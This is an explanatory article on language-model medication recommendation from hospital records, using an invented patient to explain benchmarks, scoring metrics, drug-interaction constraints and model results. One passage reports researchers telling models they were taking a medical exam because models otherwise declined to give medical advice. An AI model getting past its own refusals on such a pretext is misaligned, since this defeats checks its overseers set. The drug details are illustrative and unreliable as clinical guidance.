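# Medication recommendation by language models from longitudinal health records: safety and clinical validity

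## What is medication recommendation from patient records?

Medication recommendation is the task of proposing a set of drugs for a patient based on their health record. Researchers call the record longitudinal because it usually covers several hospital stays in chronological order. Computer scientists have built models for this task since at least 2017, at first with purpose-built neural networks and more recently with language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

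Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 71 and has type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. At her first visit she is breathless, and doctors diagnose heart failure. She goes home on furosemide (which clears excess fluid), lisinopril (for the heart and blood pressure) and metformin (for diabetes). A year later she returns with pneumonia. The admitting doctor writes in the note that penicillin once gave her hives, so the team orders levofloxacin, an antibiotic from another family, and continues her other drugs. On her third visit, a year after that, she has a blood clot in her leg, and blood tests show that her kidneys have lost most of their function. The doctors start heparin to stop the clot growing. They pause the lisinopril, keep the furosemide, and replace metformin with insulin, because metformin can build up to dangerous levels when the kidneys fail.

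To turn this history into a test, a researcher gives a model the diagnoses, procedures and drugs from the first two visits, along with the diagnoses and procedures from the third, and asks it to predict the third visit's drugs. The drugs the doctors ordered at that visit (heparin, insulin, furosemide) are called the recorded prescription and serve as the correct answer. A score measures how much the model's list overlaps with the recorded one.

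Earlier visits help a model choose suitable drugs. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), who introduced *SafeDrug*, one of the standard systems from before language models, point out that a patient with newly diagnosed hypertension should not get the same drugs as one who has had it for years, and that a model that reads only the current visit cannot tell them apart. But history can also mislead. Metformin is on both of Mrs Hale's earlier lists, and a model that copied it forward would recommend a drug that is now unsafe for her.

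### How medicines harm patients

A contraindication is a condition, allergy or other fact about a patient that makes a drug unsuitable. The patient has a contraindication to metformin at the third visit, and her penicillin allergy is another example. She is also heading towards polypharmacy, the use of many medicines at once, which clinicians often define as five or more. Each extra drug can interact with any drug already on the list, so five drugs make 10 pairs that might interact and fifteen make 105.

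*Medication without harm* (2023), a World Health Organization policy brief, defines an adverse drug event as any injury from medical treatment involving a drug, whether or not anybody made a mistake. Mrs Hale's original hives were an adverse drug event without an error, since nobody could have known she was allergic. If a doctor had read the note and prescribed penicillin again, the same hives would have been a preventable event. If a pharmacist had caught that prescription in time, there would have been an error but no injury. The brief also counts failure to prescribe a necessary drug as a prescribing error, so a short, cautious medication list is not automatically safe.

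*Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), written for the WHO, pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients and found preventable harm from medicines in about one patient in 20. A quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening. In geriatric units, the share of patients harmed was 17%. About 53% of the preventable harm arose when a clinician ordered or prescribed the drug, and 36% during monitoring afterwards. These are shares of harm, not error rates; the WHO brief cites a median error rate of 7% for medication orders in hospitals. A tool that only proposes drugs can address harm that arises at prescribing, but preventing harm during monitoring requires someone to keep checking after the order is placed.

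Panagioti and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, of which 66 million could matter clinically. Definitely preventable harm causes or contributes to 1,708 deaths a year there. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) gives a range for the UK health service from about that number to 22,000. The range is probably this wide because it is hard to attribute a death to a drug when the patient was already ill, which is a reason to treat any single figure with care.

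### What is in the record

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file of diagnoses, tests, procedures, notes and prescriptions. *Mining Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Yadav, Steinbach and colleagues, 2016) reports that EHRs in the United States are primarily used to document care for reimbursement, with research as a secondary use. This purpose affects what the record contains, as does what clinicians suspect, since a kidney test result exists only if somebody thought to order the test. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors and nurses often know things about the patient that never reach the database.

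Researchers usually receive diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), such as I50.9 for heart failure of unspecified type. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that trained coders at the Boston hospital that supplied their data assign these codes after reading the signed notes, and therefore after most of the prescribing. One stay can have up to 39 diagnoses, and their order is only a rough guide to importance because the billing department has little incentive to rank them properly. ICD has a code for penicillin allergy, but Mrs Hale's allergy will be missing from her diagnosis codes if the coder left it out.

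The same drug can appear under a brand name, a generic name or an abbreviation, so researchers commonly translate drug names into the WHO's Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, where each level is narrower than the last. Most benchmarks stop at the third level, ATC-3. This loses little information for furosemide, which shares class C03C with the closely related drugs bumetanide and torsemide. But class B01A includes both heparin and enoxaparin, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *RxEval* that only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment. A model that predicts B01A for Mrs Hale gets the same score whichever of the two a doctor then orders.

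A patient's record may list drugs that she never took, because nurses don't give every drug a doctor orders and patients don't take every drug on their home medication list. The MIMIC-IV database (Johnson et al.) stores orders in one table and doses given in another, which nurses fill by scanning barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. The hospital introduced the scanners between 2014 and 2016, so many earlier stays have only orders. Benchmarks generally grade models against orders.

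Nobody scans the barcodes on medications that patients take at home, so a record may well still list metformin months after a patient stopped taking it. Hospitals try to find out what people really take through medication reconciliation, in which staff compare the available sources and settle on one list. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, covers 94 studies of software for this work. In 92 of them, the software extracted drug information from text or images. Only two dealt with verifying an existing list.

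### Why language models, and why notes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes whole sentences by predicting repeatedly, and further training enables it to follow instructions and answer questions. Earlier recommendation models needed a different kind of input. SafeDrug, for example, takes each visit as rows of ones and zeros, with one position for every possible diagnosis, procedure or drug. It cannot use information that has no position in these rows, such as a note about hives.

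A language model can read that line as the doctor wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that past illnesses, allergies and home medicines typically appear only in free-text notes, and used GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, to extract them. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025), which presents a system named LAMO, also describes extracting key facts from clinical notes for the model to use. The ability to use these notes is a real advantage of language models and their main attraction for medication recommendation.

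This depends on the notes being available, though. Normand and colleagues worked with general-practice histories that had a median of 666 recorded events per patient and no free text. A language model given such records reads codes spelled out as words. It may still interpret those words better than an older system would, but it doesn't have the doctor's written remarks.

### The three databases behind most results

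Hospitals rarely share patient records, and privacy is a leading reason, so research on this task relies on a few public, de-identified databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, which is open to anyone who completes a course on human subjects research and signs a data use agreement. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of its successor's current release. The eICU database comes from a remote-monitoring service that Philips Healthcare runs for intensive care units. According to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), the Boston hospital does not use this service, which makes eICU an independent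 check on results from MIMIC.

Very few of these patients end up in a medication benchmark, because a longitudinal test needs at least two usable visits per patient and most have only one. The last two rows of the table show what remained after data preparation for *RES-MR* (2026), a recent language-model system.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (release 3.1) | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One Boston hospital | The same hospital | 208 US hospitals |
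| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
| Patients | 38,597 adults | 364,627 | 139,367 |
| Stays | 49,785 hospital admissions | 546,028 hospital admissions | 200,859 unit stays |
| Free-text notes | Yes | Discharge summaries and radiology reports | Removed |
| Patients (visits) in RES-MR | 4,785 (12,433) | 46,811 (156,315) | 8,544 (18,636) |
| Average drugs per visit in RES-MR | 14.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 |

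Patients average about 2.6 visits in MIMIC-III, 3.3 in MIMIC-IV and 2.2 in eICU, so "longitudinal" overstates how much history these records contain. Mrs Hale, with her three visits, is fairly typical of patients in these benchmarks, and very different from a patient whose family doctor has kept a file for thirty years.

Research teams also filter the data differently, so two papers that both report results on MIMIC-IV may not have tested the same patients. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) includes 86,670 patients with repeat admissions and 201 drug classes. *ARMED* (2026) also includes people with a single stay and has 196,194 patients and 390 drug labels, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

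MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also overlap, since both cover 2008 to 2012. Researchers can't match patients across the two databases because the curators issued new patient identifiers for MIMIC-IV. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may therefore be tested partly on patients from its training data. The curators provide a subset of MIMIC-III that avoids this problem by including only patients absent from MIMIC-IV.

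To protect privacy, the curators shift each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200 but keep the intervals between visits intact. The record therefore shows that a year passed between Mrs Hale's pneumonia and her clot, but not whether her doctors were following the 2009 or the 2021 guidelines. MIMIC-IV does, however, give a three-year range of real dates for each patient, and the LAMO team used these ranges to test their model, which was trained on MIMIC-III, separately on successive periods.

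The alternatives to MIMIC are small. The *Clinical Evidence-Guided* study also used Northwestern ICU, with 12,492 eligible patients, and SICdb, with 3,898. SICdb gives only a main diagnosis for each case, and the study dropped about a fifth of SICdb's medication records because they had no unique ATC-3 class. Most research therefore still uses MIMIC, so most findings concern people sick enough to reach an emergency department or intensive care unit in one American city.

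### Three tasks that share a name

Papers on "medication recommendation" or "medication safety" may be about quite different jobs, and a good result on one says little about the others.

The most common task is to propose a whole regimen. The model receives the codes for a hospital stay and the history before it, and returns a single list of every drug the patient should have had during the stay. Mrs Hale's test above is an example. The list has no order, doses or timing, so a drug she took for one night counts the same as one she took throughout.

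Checking an existing regimen starts from the drugs a patient is already on. Normand and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the coded histories of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and had it report whether anything needed intervention, what the problem was and what to do about it. The right answer at Mrs Hale's third visit is to stop the metformin. For many patients the right answer is to change nothing, which a model that always proposes a list of drugs cannot recommend.

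Choosing the next order is the task closest to what a hospital doctor does through the day. RxEval, by Chen and colleagues, gives a model the patient's background and everything recorded up to a certain moment in a real MIMIC-IV admission, then has it pick the next orders from a set that mixes the real ones with five wrong ones. Each option includes the drug, dose and route, which matter for a drug like methotrexate, used in low doses by mouth for rheumatoid arthritis and in high doses by vein as chemotherapy.

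This is quite different from proposing a whole regimen. Chen and colleagues compared the sets of drugs that doctors ordered at different moments of the same MIMIC-IV admission. On average, only about 5% of the drugs in any two sets combined appeared in both. A single list for the whole stay merges largely unrelated decisions. All five earlier benchmarks they compare with RxEval, including SafeDrug's and LAMO's, use such a list.

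## How is choosing a set of drugs turned into a computation?

A medication recommendation model selects drugs from a fixed list called the drug vocabulary. The list's length, M, depends on how researchers group the drugs. Yang and colleagues used 131 ATC-3 classes for SafeDrug. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same database, MIMIC-III, but with 151 individual drugs.

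The standard formulation represents a patient's record as a sequence of visits, each stored as rows of ones and zeros for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The task is to predict the current visit's row of drugs. SafeDrug uses only the diagnoses and procedures, so its input doesn't show whether a patient used to take metformin. Other systems also use the drugs from earlier visits. *Knowledge-Induced Medicine Prescribing Network for Medication Recommendation* (Mulyadi and Suk, 2023) includes these along with age, gender and ethnicity. The formulation also includes a table with a row and a column for every drug, with a 1 wherever an interaction list flags the pair.

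Each box is either ticked or blank, so 151 drugs allow 2¹⁵¹ different lists, or about 3 × 10⁴⁵. Even if a list must contain exactly 27 drugs, about 5 × 10²⁹ lists are possible. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need more than ten trillion years to check them all.

The usual solution is to split the problem into M separate questions, one for each drug. The model gives each drug a score, often between 0 and 1, and a program keeps every drug above a cutoff, which is 0.5 in SafeDrug. Training also treats each drug separately. For each drug that the doctors ordered, the training error grows by the negative logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. For each drug they did not order, a higher score adds more error. The model then needs only 151 scores per patient, but it considers each drug independently of the others.

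### Comparing a list with the recorded prescription

Suppose a model recommends furosemide, insulin, lisinopril and metformin for Mrs Hale's third visit. The recorded prescription was heparin, insulin and furosemide, so the two lists share two drugs. Suppose also that the interaction list flags one of the six pairs of recommended drugs, furosemide and lisinopril, which together can lower blood pressure too much.

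| Measure | Formula | For Mrs Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Shared drugs ÷ recommended drugs | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Shared drugs ÷ recorded drugs | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.67 ÷ 1.17 = 0.57 |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared drugs ÷ drugs in either list | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| DDI rate | Flagged pairs ÷ all pairs in the recommended list | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |

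Precision falls when a model adds drugs the doctors did not order, and recall falls when it leaves out drugs they did. F1 and Jaccard each combine the two. On any single visit F1 equals 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so a paper that reports a gain in both is reporting a single improvement. Many papers also report PRAUC, which scores the model's ranking of the drugs before any cutoff. It averages the precision at each place where a recorded drug appears. If Mrs Hale's three drugs came first, second and fifth, PRAUC would be the average of 1, 1 and 0.6, or 0.87.

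None of these numbers reflects that metformin could seriously harm her. They would all be the same if the model had recommended a harmless vitamin instead. The missing heparin counts the same as any other missed drug, even though the clot may grow without it. The measures also penalize good alternatives. Chen and colleagues point out that either metoprolol or carvedilol is a reasonable choice for heart failure, but a model gets no credit for picking the one the doctor did not order.

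Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, tried to give partial credit for near misses. They compared each missed drug with its closest relative in the recommended list, using the first four levels of the tree of ATC codes. The penalty is 0 if the two drugs share a fourth-level code, rises by 0.25 for each level up to their nearest shared class, and is 1 if they have no class in common. Under this rule, a list with warfarin instead of heparin gets a penalty of only 0.25 for Mrs Hale, although warfarin takes several days to work and her clot needs treatment now. Enoxaparin, which is unsafe given her kidney function, gets no penalty because it shares heparin's fourth-level code. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to check whether distance in the tree corresponds to clinical harm.

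One study fine-tuned a language model based on Meerkat-8B, a medical model, to score the 300 most frequent fourth-level drug classes in MIMIC-IV. It then applied different cutoffs to the same scores, so its results clearly show the effect of the cutoff.

| Lowest score kept | Average number of drug classes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 11.7 | 0.522 | 0.551 |
| 0.18 | 16.4 | 0.443 | 0.661 |
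| 0.07 | 28.5 | 0.315 | 0.813 |

To include four-fifths of the drugs the doctors ordered, the model had to produce a list in which more than two-thirds of the entries were drugs they had not ordered. A prescriber might choose from such a list, but nobody could give a patient everything on it. Gu and colleagues also tried a stricter target, which averaged the mismatch over the worst-matched quarter of each patient's drugs. At the tightest setting, the average list grew to 63 drug classes and precision fell to 0.166.

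One system can score very differently on two versions of the same database. Yang and colleagues reported a Jaccard of 0.52 for SafeDrug on MIMIC-III, but it scored 0.36 when Fan and colleagues ran it on their own version. Most of the gap probably comes from the data. Individual drugs are harder to predict than broad classes, and papers also differ in which orders they count. Mulyadi and Suk kept only the drugs prescribed within 24 hours of admission, about 12 per stay, whereas prescriptions in Fan and colleagues' data average 23.4 drugs.

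The DDI rate also shifts, because it depends on the interaction list. Both teams took their lists from TWOSIDES, a public database of drug pairs linked to side effects. Yang and colleagues had 448 flagged pairs among their drug classes, and Fan and colleagues' data has 1,425 among its drugs. By these lists, 8.1% of the pairs that doctors ordered were flagged in one version of MIMIC-III and 13.7% in the other. A low rate does not by itself establish that a prescription is safer.

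### When the risk belongs to a pair

Scoring each drug separately cannot capture interactions between drugs. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital treat a certain infection with piperacillin and the other half with cefepime, two antibiotics that cover much the same bacteria. A well-trained model scores each drug at about 0.5, which is correct for each drug alone. A cutoff of 0.4 would then give the patient both antibiotics and a cutoff of 0.6 would give neither, so no cutoff selects just one. Fan and colleagues found similar duplicates when they used a language model to judge each drug separately. For one patient, it recommended piperacillin alongside ampicillin, another antibiotic with overlapping uses. Its lists also had a DDI rate of 13.4%, close to the 13.7% in the recorded prescriptions, as expected from a model trained to reproduce them.

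One remedy is to discourage flagged pairs during training. Yang and colleagues trained SafeDrug to avoid giving both drugs in a flagged pair high scores by multiplying the two scores together and adding the result to the training error. They set a target for the DDI rate and applied this penalty only when a patient's list exceeded it. With a target of 8%, the lists averaged 20.8 drugs, with a Jaccard of 0.525. With a target of zero, they averaged 13.8 drugs, with a Jaccard of 0.420, and still had a DDI rate of 0.7%. The penalty doesn't guarantee that a particular patient's list will meet the target, because the program still applies the cutoff to one drug at a time.

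The other remedy is to keep the scores and correct the list afterwards. For example, six drugs might have the scores A 0.90, B 0.85, C 0.80, D 0.75, E 0.40 and F 0.35. The list must contain three drugs, none of which interact with each other. A interacts with B, C and D.

The obvious repair method is greedy, so it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never goes back. It starts with the three highest-scoring drugs, A, B and C. A conflicts with both B and C, so the method drops those two, which score lower than A. It then fills the two empty places with the highest-scoring drugs that do not conflict with A. D conflicts with A, so the method adds E and F. The final list is A, E and F, with a total score of 1.65.

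The best permitted list is B, C, D, with a total score of 2.40. Greedy repair misses it because it keeps A, the highest-scoring single drug, and removes the next three. Each removal makes sense for the pair being considered, but by the end no good drugs are left to replace the ones removed.

Suppose the doctors ordered A, B and C. The greedy list has one drug in common with theirs out of five across both lists, a Jaccard of 0.2. The best-scoring list has two in common out of four, a Jaccard of 0.5. No permitted list can do better, because the recorded prescription breaks the rule by including two flagged pairs, A–B and A–C. A model can therefore score higher on accuracy by copying combinations that the constraint forbids. Doctors often accept a flagged pair knowingly and watch the patient for trouble, so the conflict does not show whether the prescription or the rule was wrong.

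A repair method that always removes the drug with the most conflicts would have solved this example. In the starting list, drug A has two conflicts, and B and C have one each. The method would therefore drop A first, keep B and C, and fill the gap with D.

That method fails on other patients, though. Suppose the drugs are P 0.95, Q 0.50, R 0.45, S 0.44 and T 0.43, and P interacts with Q and R. The method starts with P, Q and R, drops P because it has two conflicts, and adds S, for a total of 1.39. The best list is P, S and T, at 1.82, which plain greedy repair finds. Swapping one drug at a time does not improve the method's result, because P cannot come back until both Q and R have gone, and replacing either of them with T lowers the total.

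### Choosing the whole set at once

The alternative is to choose all the drugs together. Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, a study from the American health services company Optum, measured how much this helps. They gave every method the same fixed drug scores from FLAME, Fan and colleagues' language-model system. The scores came from codes and earlier prescriptions in MIMIC-III, without the doctors' notes.

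For each visit they also fixed the number of drugs, K, and a budget, B, the largest number of flagged pairs the list may contain. They set K to the number of drugs that FLAME's scores would produce with a suitable cutoff, 26.8 on average. Fixing K stops a method from meeting the interaction limit simply by recommending fewer drugs. They tested three limits on the DDI rate, 13.6%, 10% and 8%. A list of 27 drugs contains 351 pairs, so these limits allow 48, 35 and 28 flagged pairs. The loosest limit is close to the rate in the doctors' own prescriptions.

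They then wrote the choice as an integer program, a standard form that lets general-purpose software solve problems with whole-number answers. Each drug i has a score sᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the list includes the drug and 0 if not. Each flagged pair has a variable yᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the list includes both drugs.

| Line of the program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ | Makes the total score of the chosen drugs as high as possible |
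| Σ xᵢ = K | Requires exactly K drugs |
| Σ yᵢⱼ ≤ B | Allows at most B flagged pairs |
| yᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1 | Forces yᵢⱼ up to 1 when the list includes both drugs |
| yᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ | Holds yᵢⱼ at 0 when either drug is missing |
| xᵢ is 0 or 1; yᵢⱼ is between 0 and 1 | Rules out half a drug |

Whether a list contains both drugs in a pair is a product, xᵢ times xⱼ, but this kind of software accepts only sums, so the program needs pair variables. In the six-drug example, if the list contains A and B, the fourth line becomes y ≥ 1 + 1 − 1, so y is 1, which exceeds a budget of zero. If the list contains only A, the fourth line becomes y ≥ 0, and the fifth line keeps y at 0. The full program has 151 drug variables and 1,425 pair variables.

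The software can find the best list without trying them all. It first solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions, such as 0.6 of a drug, and the best total for this version is at least as high as that of any real list. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with a particular drug in the list and one without it, and repeats the process on each. It discards a branch when the branch's best fractional total is no better than the total of a real list already found. Agarwal and colleagues report that the software found a provably best list for every visit.

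The best set is the one with the highest total score, so it depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If A's score in the six-drug example were 1.70 instead of 0.90, A would still rank first, but the set A, E, F would total 2.45 and beat B, C, D. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with raw scores, probabilities and ranks. Exact selection beat the best repair method on all three scales at all three limits.

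### How much exact selection gains

Agarwal and colleagues compared the program with three repair methods, using Jaccard similarity on the held-out test patients. The methods were greedy repair, repair that removes the drug with the most conflicts first, and that second method followed by one-for-one swaps.

| Method | 13.6% limit | 10% limit | 8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy repair | 0.4107 | 0.3920 | 0.3790 |
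| Most-conflicted drug first | 0.4155 | 0.4035 | 0.3937 |
| Most-conflicted drug first, then swaps | 0.4186 | 0.4062 | 0.3963 |
| Exact selection | 0.4207 | 0.4112 | 0.4027 |

Exact selection outperformed the other methods at every limit, and its advantage grew as the limit tightened. At 8%, it beat the best repair method by 0.0064 (95% confidence interval 0.0049 to 0.0078), and by 0.0061 in a separate validation group. A poor early choice has little effect when many high-scoring lists satisfy the limit, but it can rule out most of them when few do.

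Exact selection's gain over the best repair is reliable but small, about one extra matching drug for every six patients by the study's count, on lists of nearly 27 drugs. Tightening the constraint from the loosest to the strictest limit lowered the exact method's own Jaccard from 0.4207 to 0.4027, a drop almost three times as large as its lead over the best repair. Better information has a much larger effect than either. When Fan and colleagues removed the clinical notes from FLAME, its Jaccard fell from 0.4836 to 0.4104.

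Agarwal and colleagues report that, at the strict limit, exact selection kept more recorded drugs than any repair method and removed more unrecorded ones, about two per patient. However, the length of the list is fixed, so the program must replace every drug it removes, whereas a prescriber who drops a drug because of an interaction may decide that the patient needs no substitute. Of the 3.4 drugs the program removed from the average list, 1.4 were recorded, but only 0.8 of the replacements were. The average list therefore contained about half a drug more that the doctors had not ordered than it did before any constraint.

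A budget is also crude. With a limit of 28 flagged pairs, the first 28 carry no penalty, the 29th is forbidden, and a mild interaction uses up as much of the budget as a deadly one. *HEM-Med* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), built on records from 149 hospitals in eICU, replaces the budget with penalties. It adds up the evidence for each drug and for the length of the list, then subtracts points for interactions and for duplicate drugs within a therapeutic category. More severe interactions carry larger penalties, but the system reduces the penalty when doctors often prescribe the two drugs together. For a pair with severity 0.8, the penalty is 0.72 if the confidence that doctors combine the drugs is 0.1, and 0.08 if it is 0.9 (before a common weighting factor). Doctors do manage many interactions safely, but this adjustment also lowers the penalty for dangerous combinations that have become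 habitual.

When Xiao and colleagues switched off this selection step, Jaccard fell from 0.325 to 0.284 and the DDI rate rose from 8.3% to 12.5%. Lowering the DDI rate usually reduces agreement with the doctors, but here removing the step worsened both. This is probably because the step also controls the length of the list and prevents duplicates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the interaction penalty.

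### What a set of drugs leaves out

Every method so far returns a set of drug names. Agarwal and colleagues note that their constraint leaves out the patient's allergies, organ function and reasons for treatment, as well as dose, timing and the severity of each interaction. Some of this would be easy to add. Setting metformin's variable to 0 would rule it out for Mrs Hale, and this condition is simpler than an interaction because it involves only one drug. The hard part is reading her kidney results and applying the right rule.

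Dose and route are harder to add, because a set records only which drugs are chosen. A small dose of heparin under the skin prevents clots, while treating Mrs Hale's existing clot takes a much larger dose, usually as a continuous drip into a vein. Both tick the same box, so a prediction of heparin counts as a match even if it stands for the preventive dose. Splitting each of the 151 drugs into three doses and two routes would produce 906 boxes, many with too few examples to learn from. *REFINE*, a 2023 deep-learning system, instead models how a patient's doses have risen or fallen over time. Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice format avoids the problem.

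The set also omits timing, which affects the DDI rate. If it covers a whole stay, a drug from the first day and a drug from the tenth count as a pair, even if the first had left the patient's body before the second was given. The drugs ordered at different moments of a stay barely overlap, so some of the flagged pairs in recorded prescriptions were probably never in the patient at the same time. Restricting the set to the first 24 hours, as Mulyadi and Suk did, reduces this problem but leaves out later treatment.

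A set also gives no duration, so nothing in it would end Mrs Hale's levofloxacin after a week or so.

A set also cannot express a decision to stop a drug. When Mrs Hale is taken off metformin, the recorded prescription leaves it unmarked, just like the hundred or more drugs that nobody considered. A model that leaves metformin out gets no credit for identifying the danger, and its output includes no instruction for the nurse or Mrs Hale to stop the tablets she has at home.

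## How do language models produce a drug list from a record?

Newer systems reuse many ideas from the networks that came before language models. LEAP (2017) reads the diagnoses from the current visit and picks drugs one at a time, taking the drugs already picked into account. It ignores earlier visits. GAMENet (2019) keeps a memory that pairs the patient's condition at each past visit with the drugs from that visit. It compares the current condition with the stored ones and draws on the drugs from the closest matches. It also uses two graphs, one linking drugs that doctors prescribe together and one linking drugs that interact.

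SafeDrug (2021) represents each drug by its molecular structure, since molecules with similar parts often act similarly, and adds an adjustable penalty for drug interactions. MICRON (2021) starts from the list at the last visit and predicts which drugs to add and remove. COGNet (2022) writes its list one drug at a time, either copying each drug from an earlier visit or predicting it from the whole vocabulary. The copying step could bring back Mrs Hale's metformin. MICRON and COGNet both need an earlier prescription, so they cannot produce a list for a first-time patient.

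Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but Zhao, Fan and colleagues ran all these models on one version of MIMIC-III, with 6,226 patients and 151 drugs (*Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, 2025).

| Model | F1 | Average drugs per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.493 | 16.7 |
| LEAP | 0.459 | 19.7 |
| GAMENet | 0.540 | 19.7 |
| SafeDrug | 0.504 | 22.7 |
| MICRON | 0.542 | 20.5 |
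| COGNet | 0.540 | 29.4 |
| RAREMed (2024) | 0.579 | 23.5 |
| Recorded prescriptions | – | 22.9 |

Logistic regression is a decades-old method that gives each medical code a weight for each drug and adds up the weights. It beat LEAP and came close to SafeDrug. RAREMed, which learns how medical codes relate to each other before learning to predict drugs, was the best of the older models, but it led logistic regression by only 0.087.

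### Writing the record as text

A language model needs the record in words. *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called LEADER, which uses a fixed template to turn the record into text. The template gives the number of intensive care visits, then the names of the diagnoses, procedures and drugs for each past visit, then the current diagnoses and procedures. It ends with an unfinished sentence about what the patient should be prescribed. The text is shorter for a first-time patient, so the same model can handle first-time and returning patients.

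Zhao and colleagues trained their system, LAMO, on four versions of the same records and found that it performed much better with names than with code numbers. Its F1 was 0.435 with code numbers alone, worse than logistic regression. It was 0.595 with the official short titles, 0.600 with the long titles, and 0.629 with concise names that GPT-4 wrote from the long titles.

The F1 score rose with the concise names, although they are not always accurate. One of the sample renamings the team gave GPT-4 turns a code for "unspecified" hypertensive kidney disease with end-stage failure into "Malignant Hypertensive End Stage Renal Disease". The original code does not indicate malignant hypertension, which is an emergency.

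A model that writes freely may name a drug that is not in the vocabulary or use a name that the program cannot match. One solution is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about each drug. Liu and colleagues instead replaced the part of the model that produces words with a layer that gives every drug a score between 0 and 1.

### Asking a model without training it

The simplest way to use a language model is to describe the patient and ask which drugs to prescribe. Zhao and colleagues asked separately about each of the 151 drugs. They told the model it was taking a medical exam, because many models otherwise decline to give medical advice. They then asked it to "judge whether the candidate drug is effective and safe for the patient" and allowed only yes or no.

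The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered yes for an average of 85.8 of the 151 candidate drugs per admission, while the recorded prescriptions averaged 22.9. It approved 82% of the recorded drugs, but only 23% of the drugs it approved were in the record. Its F1 was 0.354. GPT-3.5 approved an average of 54.5 drugs, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 approved 150.9.

The wording of the question probably caused many of GPT-4's excess recommendations. A mild laxative or a vitamin is safe for most patients and effective for something, so "yes" is often a defensible answer even when nobody would order the drug. The model also answered each question separately, so the length of its list, which reached 80 drugs, could not affect its answers.

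One model, PMC-LLaMA, received a stricter prompt, which told it to approve only "necessary, safe, and appropriate" drugs, but it still approved 83 of the 151. This is weak evidence about GPT-4, because PMC-LLaMA could hardly tell the drugs apart. It found 58% of the recorded drugs, while picking 83 at random would find about 55%. Zhao and colleagues did not run a fair test, which would give GPT-4 the same patients and change only the question.

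The researchers also tested the models' general knowledge of drugs and diseases, with no patient involved. When GPT-4 had to label each pair as either an indication or a contraindication, it got 94% of the contraindicated pairs right. When it could also answer "unknown", it got only 38% right and chose "unknown" for 59%. The prompt for choosing drugs had no such option, so GPT-4 had to answer yes or no even when it was uncertain. Llama 3 did far worse on the two-way question, labelling 88% of the contraindicated pairs as indications.

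Two later studies tested newer models without training them for the task. *Awaken the Giant* (Lv, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used small open models. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's models and gave them only codes, without notes. Both used MIMIC-III with broad drug classes, so their F1 scores are not comparable with GPT-4's, but the length of each list relative to the record is informative.

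| Model | Source | Drugs or classes listed | Recorded | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zhao and colleagues | 85.8 | 22.9 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lv and colleagues | 46.6 | 19.8 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-8B | Lv and colleagues | 35.5 | 19.8 | 0.358 |
| GPT-4o | Kang and colleagues | 28.0 | 19.6 | 0.367 |
| GPT-5 | Kang and colleagues | 13.4 | 19.6 | 0.448 |

The small open models still listed about twice as many drugs as the doctors ordered, while GPT-5 listed about a third fewer. A shorter list is not necessarily safer, since leaving out heparin could also harm Mrs Hale. GPT-5's F1 was also well below logistic regression's 0.649 on the same data, partly because logistic regression had learned this hospital's prescribing habits from thousands of its prescriptions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest general model in these comparisons, so the results may well understate what current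 models can do.

### LAMO: training on the hospital's own answers

LAMO also uses the yes-or-no question but trains a model on the answers in the record. Zhao and colleagues started from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Retraining all of them takes a lot of computation, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Each drug has its own adapter. The program checks all 151 drugs and lists those with a yes.

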